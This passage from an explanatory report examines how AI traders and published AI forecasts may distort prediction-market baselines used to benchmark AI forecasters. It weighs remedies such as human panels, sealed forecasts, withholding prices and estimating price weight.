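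Bond traders may also have responded to an election forecast. In *MBS Live Recap*, a commentary on the mortgage bond market, Graham describes an election day when traders acted on an untested forecasting tool that came with a warning that it might be inaccurate. The account suggests that traders will use a forecast of unknown quality when they have little else to go on, but it doesn't separate the tool's effect from other influences on bond prices that day.

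Prices can also stay far from well-known forecasts. According to BloombergQuint's *How Election Night Unfolded, Minute by Minute*, PredictIt and the main betting markets gave Biden a 63% chance on the eve of the 2020 presidential election, while FiveThirtyEight and The Economist gave him more than 90%. Traders had been able to read both models' forecasts for months. Market prices differed from the leading models' forecasts again in autumn 2024.

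These gaps show that published models didn't determine the price, but they don't show that the models had no effect. Suppose traders would have given Biden a 54% chance without any models, and the models' forecast was 90%. If the forecast had a weight of 0.25 in the price, the price would be 63 cents. The price would also be 63 cents if the forecast had no weight and traders would have given Biden a 63% chance anyway. We can't tell these two cases apart from the final gap alone.

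A new release from an election model might barely move the price even if traders trust the model completely, because much of its information comes from polls that traders may have already reacted to. Traders could still learn from the model how to combine the polls, but this might move the price gradually over weeks, without a jump on any one day.

### Responses to AI forecasts

No published study appears to have documented a prediction-market price moving because an AI forecast was published, although such moves may have gone unrecorded. FutureSearch and Preseen place bets themselves, and Mantic's customers can trade on forecasts the public doesn't see, so these cases don't show whether traders react when a developer publishes a forecast.

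*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems that use language models, calls for methods to handle the related problem of feedback between forecasts in use and the outcomes they predict. A benchmark could avoid this feedback by choosing questions whose outcomes forecasts can't influence, such as questions about the weather, but the market prices it uses as a baseline could still react to the models' published forecasts.

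The effect of a single AI forecast would be hard to detect. In the Manifold experiment, the gap between the two groups after a week had a standard error of about 0.45 points with 817 markets. With 100 similar markets, it would be about 1.3 points. If published forecasts moved prices by one point in each direction, the two-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. Measuring prices within minutes of publication would reduce the noise from other news, but would miss trades by people who read the forecast later.

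Even a small price move could matter to an evaluator. If a perfectly accurate forecast is ten points from the old price, a one-point move towards it reduces the model's edge by 19%, but would be hard to detect in a sample of 100 markets.

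## Baselines that exclude or measure AI influence

No single change to an evaluation removes every problem that AI traders cause, so the best remedy depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator who only wants to rank models needs to change much less than one who wants to claim that AI forecasts better than people.

### Scoring against outcomes only

The simplest remedy is to publish each model's Brier score without comparing it to market prices. AI traders then can't affect the scores unless they affect the events being forecast, and the scores are enough to rank models that answered the same questions. But raw scores are hard to interpret without a reference level.

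*Foresight Arena* splits the average Brier score into the uncertainty of the questions, the model's calibration error, and how well its forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. On Polymarket questions from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 separated events slightly better than the market price did (0.065 against 0.058) but was slightly less well calibrated (an error of 0.011 against 0.008). The model's scores depend only on its forecasts and the outcomes, but it could see market prices and may have partly copied them.

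Organisers can compare forecasters who answered different questions by estimating each question's difficulty from how well the forecasters did on it, as Bastani and colleagues do for ForecastBench's dataset questions. The estimate depends on who took part. If every model in a new round is better than the old ones, the new questions will look easier, and the scores may hide the improvement. Keeping an old model in every round helps to distinguish easier questions from better models, provided the old model can still read current news.

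### Fresh human panels

Researchers can compare models with a panel of people who forecast the same questions at the same time, instead of with a market. Metaculus ran such a comparison between January and April 2026. Its tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of those questions.

Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, then combined the forecasts of the top ten into a team. If it had ranked them on the 99 questions that both groups answered, some would have been chosen because they got lucky on those questions. The score for each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the bot team gave the outcome 54% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bot team would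 score about −10.5.

The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247). The last column of the table converts each season's score into the typical gap between the two teams' probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
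| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |

The comparison doesn't use a market baseline, so AI traders can't have produced this narrowing by changing one. Differences between the seasons' questions may explain part of the narrowing.

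Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every bot. A bot named cassi, presumably from Cassi AI, ranked below all ten, even though Cassi's system later overtook the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. These results are compatible because the bot's score was uncertain, the bot may have been a different version of the system, and the system could start from a market price on every ForecastBench market question.

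The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days and could use slightly fresher news. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. But in its published procedure, Metaculus doesn't mention blocking prediction-market sites, where traders might well bet on some of the same questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

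People on a panel may also consult AI. Metaculus bars people from helping the bots, but its analysis doesn't state a rule on people using AI. Such use could greatly reduce AI's measured edge. In the constructed example where AI's error is half of people's, AI's true edge is 0.0075, but the measured edge would be only about 0.0033 if the panel gave AI forecasts a weight of 0.3 in its own. An organiser could ask forecasters to record what they consulted, or randomly assign half the panel to work without AI and compare the halves. Both methods rely on forecasters' honesty if they work from home.

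Panels are also expensive. The ten professionals made 984 forecasts. At half an hour each, that would be nearly 500 hours of skilled work, and the resulting interval was still more than seven points wide. Halving its width would take about four times as many questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the professionals forecast only a subset of questions each season.

Organisers can reduce the noise by pooling several seasons. The human baselines on Metaculus's model leaderboard average all the questions that both people and bots have answered since the first model joined, so they mix forecasts made before people had good AI help with forecasts made after. A new panel, such as ForecastBench's planned superforecaster round, avoids this mixing, but its results will also become outdated.

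### Questions that no market trades

A question that no market trades has no price for a model to copy or for AI traders to influence. Metaculus said in an early description of its bot tournaments that it preferred questions whose probability would be hard to look up on its own site or elsewhere, so that bots couldn't succeed just by copying. It also gave the bots some questions before revealing the community's forecast.

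A question without its own market may still have closely related ones. Suppose an evaluator asks whether economic growth will exceed 2%, while contracts on growth above 1.5% and above 2.5% trade at 80 and 40 cents. A model could answer 60% by averaging the two prices. The evaluator would need to search for related markets when the question opens and again before it closes, because an exchange may list one in the meantime.

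Questions that nobody trades probably differ from those people bet on. Many come from regular data series, which suit AI, so a good result on them may be weak evidence of how well an AI forecasts elections or wars. Without a market price or a human panel, the evaluator also has no baseline for judging the AI's forecasts.

### Earlier prices and sealed forecasts

An evaluator who uses a market price as a baseline can keep the forecast from affecting it by recording the price before anyone who might trade sees the forecast. If a developer sends forecasts to customers on Monday and publishes them on Wednesday, a price from Tuesday may already reflect them. Recording the price early takes almost no effort, but it doesn't remove the influence of AI traders who were already in the market.

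A price from a single moment can also be wrong by chance. Random noise with a standard deviation of three percentage points would add 0.0009 to the market's expected Brier score, and therefore to every model's edge. Averaging the price over an hour would reduce the noise but bring in older information. *Foresight Arena* instead limits the noise by choosing markets with heavy recent trading.

It also keeps forecasts secret until it has recorded the price:

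1. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect, opens a round of about seven Polymarket questions. Every AI agent gets the same ones.
2. Each agent chooses its probabilities and adds a random secret number. It runs them through a hash function, which produces a short code that nobody can practically reverse, and submits only the code before the deadline.
3. At the deadline, the benchmark records the midpoint between bid and ask in each market.
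4. Each agent reveals its probabilities and secret number. The contract recalculates the code and accepts the forecasts only if it matches.
5. Once the markets resolve, the contract reads the outcomes from the settlement system that Polymarket uses and calculates the Brier scores and market edges.

The secret number prevents others from guessing likely forecasts and checking whether they produce the same code. Agents can't change their answers after the deadline or copy competitors' forecasts from the same round.

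The procedure doesn't stop agents from copying the market or remove other models' influence on the market. The agents don't trade as part of the benchmark, but they can look up the current price and the past week's prices, and they make their forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Sealing a forecast also doesn't stop its owner from trading on it privately. Readers can't verify the whole procedure from the blockchain because Polymarket keeps its order book elsewhere. Someone has to supply the midpoint, and checking it requires a separate record of prices.

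In 50 rounds between January and April 2026, each agent made about 350 forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest edge over the market, at 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036. The edges of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were slightly smaller, and none of the three was statistically significant. *Foresight Arena* calculates that 350 forecasts are enough to detect an edge of 0.02 with 80% probability, but that detecting an edge of 0.005 would require about 5,600.

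These numbers assume that a model typically differs from the price by 15 points. Claude's standard error suggests a typical gap of about seven points. If so, about 1,100 forecasts would be enough to detect an edge of 0.005. Collecting them at seven questions a round would still take around 160 rounds, or about a year at the benchmark's pace, and the developer might replace the model before then.

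### Withholding the price

Hiding the market price from the model prevents direct copying and shows how well the model forecasts without it. The search tool in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) blocks the websites of the largest prediction markets. When the AI system had access to prices on a set of ForecastBench questions, it scored 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price alone and 0.109 for the best language model in the benchmark's original study.

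*AIA Forecaster* warns that giving models access to market prices can hide differences between them. If two models each move nine-tenths of the way from their own forecast to the price, only a tenth of the difference between their forecasts remains. An evaluator would then learn little about how the models compare on questions without markets.

A model with web search can still find market odds quoted in news articles when the exchanges' websites are blocked. *Methodology*, the documentation of a small teaching project, says its models never see the Polymarket price, but they can search the web. A log of every page a model opened would let the evaluator find these leaks and report results without the affected questions. A stricter block would remove more leaks but also more legitimate news.

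Withholding market prices from the models being tested does not change who set those prices. *Methodology* still scores its models against the market, but it describes the market as a crowd of "many humans and bots". This wording avoids presenting the price as independent of AI, but it also means the paper cannot claim to have compared AI with people.

### Removing bots and recalculating the price

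An evaluator might try to recover a human baseline by labelling bot accounts and recalculating the price without them. This is straightforward when a site averages separate forecasts. If three people forecast 30, 40 and 50% and two bots forecast 70 and 80%, the median is 50% with the bots and 40% without them. Metaculus did something similar in its spring analysis, when it removed all other entrants and ranked its own 65 bots only against one another. Removing the bots gives a purely human forecast only if the people hadn't seen the bots' forecasts.

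Removing AI traders' trades from the record doesn't show what the price would have been without them on an order book, because the other traders would have acted differently. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts at every whole-cent price from 51 to 60 cents. An AI trader buys the 500 contracts priced from 51 to 55 cents. A person who puts the chance at 60% then buys the 400 priced from 56 to 59 cents, so the cheapest remaining offer is at 60 cents. Without the AI trader, that person might have bought all 900 contracts, and the cheapest remaining offer would have been the same.

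Suppose the evaluator deletes the AI trader's order and replays the person's purchase of 400 contracts. The person then buys the contracts priced from 51 to 54 cents, leaving the cheapest offer at 55. But if the AI trader had never been in the market, a person with enough money would have bought all 900 contracts priced below 60 cents. The cheapest remaining offer would therefore have been 60 cents with or without the AI trader, so the recalculation is wrong to show that the AI trader raised it by five cents.

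Deleting an AI trader's orders and recalculating the price can also remove too little of the AI's influence. If people copied the AI trader's purchase, their orders remain in the record, so the AI forecast still influences the recalculated price. Market makers would also have posted different offers if they hadn't expected to trade against bots.

AI trading can change how other traders' models work. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a financial market in which investors combine private information with forecasts from public data. When some investors adopted more capable AI, a measure of how clearly prices revealed private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26, then to 2.07 after investors retrained their models on the new prices. In one example, much of the further loss came from investors who hadn't upgraded. Deleting the upgraded investors' orders would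 therefore not remove the changes in how everyone else traded. The paper doesn't model a prediction market, but traders in prediction markets can also retrain on past prices.

Even if a site required every bot to register, the labels would miss people who follow a chatbot's forecast and trade by hand.

### Estimating price weight

Nobody can observe the market without AI, but researchers could estimate how much the price responds when AI forecasts change. Versions of two possible designs already exist in a study of trading bots during AI service outages and in the random trades on Manifold, but neither measured the weight of AI forecasts in a prediction market. No published study appears to have used model releases or differences in automated access to do this.

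Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026, then examined cryptocurrency trading bots on the Ethereum and Base blockchains. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of Ethereum accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). Bots already running continued to trade. During outages at any of the AI companies, Ethereum arbitrage was at 99% of its usual level (96% to 102%).

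These bots' owners therefore seem to use AI to write code but not to make each trade, which has to happen within milliseconds. An outage would have more effect on a trader who asks a language model for a forecast before betting on an election. But the trader's earlier forecasts would still influence the price, because the trader would still hold the contracts. The outage would affect the price mainly when news arrived. If the news would normally raise both human and AI forecasts by ten points, and AI forecasts had a weight of 0.2 in the price, the price would rise by only eight points until the service returned.

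Such a test could easily mislead. Traders may switch to another company's model during an outage, which would make AI's weight look too small. Of the AI outages with a stated cause, 27% came from cloud services that AI companies rely on, and these failures could also affect an exchange or its traders. Wu found that liquidations, in which bots sell off the collateral behind risky loans, fell to about a quarter of their usual number during outages in the main sample. But liquidations depend on sudden price swings, and Wu couldn't establish that the outages caused the fall. Trading on prediction markets also comes in bursts, so it could be similarly hard to tell whether an outage caused a change there.

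Model releases would give a more direct estimate because they change AI forecasts. On release day, a researcher could run the old and new models on several hundred open questions, then check whether prices moved towards the new model's forecasts. If AI forecasts had a weight of 0.1 and every AI trader switched models, the price should rise by one point for every ten points the new forecast was above the old one. If other news typically moved prices by five points over the same period and the two models typically differed by ten, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 questions and 0.02 with 500. A weight of 0.1 would therefore be detectable, but 0.02 would not.

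Prices might also move towards the new model's forecasts because those forecasts were right and later news supported them, so the researcher should measure the move within hours of the release.

An exchange could allow automated orders in a random half of its new markets and compare the accuracy of prices in the two halves. Comparing existing exchanges with and without automated access would be easier, but those exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions. The randomised experiment would still measure the effect of all trading programs, not just those that use AI forecasts, and arbitrageurs trading by hand could carry price changes from one half to the other.

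Random trades like those on Manifold show how slowly a market corrects an uninformative order, but not how much of its price comes from AI. They also alter prices that real people use. A developer could test a particular model's influence more directly by having it forecast many questions, publishing a random half of the forecasts at once and holding back the rest for a week. If prices moved further towards the published forecasts than towards the withheld ones, the difference would reflect publication's influence. Suppose the forecasts are typically ten points from the price, publication moves prices half a point towards them, and other news moves prices by five points. The developer would need about 1,600 markets for the effect to be two standard errors above zero. The result would apply only to that model's published forecasts, not to all the AI forecasts behind the price.

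### What an evaluation should report

Most evaluators can't run such experiments, but they can describe their market baseline well enough for readers to judge it. The table shows a minimal description, using invented details for a question about an interest-rate cut.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Venue and type of price | Polymarket, midpoint between bid and ask |
| Time stamps | Forecast at 11:50 UTC on 3 November, price at 12:00 |
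| Liquidity | Bid 54 cents, ask 56 cents, $4,000 on offer within two cents of the midpoint, $90,000 traded in total |
| What the model saw | No price in the prompt; web search on; exchange sites blocked; one page quoted the odds |
| When the forecast became public | Customers on 4 November, everyone on 6 November |

The venue determines whether bots can trade and whether the number is a price or an average of people's forecasts. The two time stamps show whether the market could have used news that the model didn't have. Here they are only ten minutes apart, so a large difference in information is unlikely, though a sudden announcement could cause one.

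Total trading volume isn't enough to judge liquidity, because most of the trading may have happened months earlier. With $4,000 on offer, a single trader with a few thousand dollars could have shifted the price just before the evaluator recorded it.

The model may have copied the odds from the page that quoted them, so the evaluator should also report the results without that question. Customers first saw the forecast a day after the evaluator recorded the baseline price, so its release to them can't have moved that price, but the developer should also disclose any earlier trades it made.
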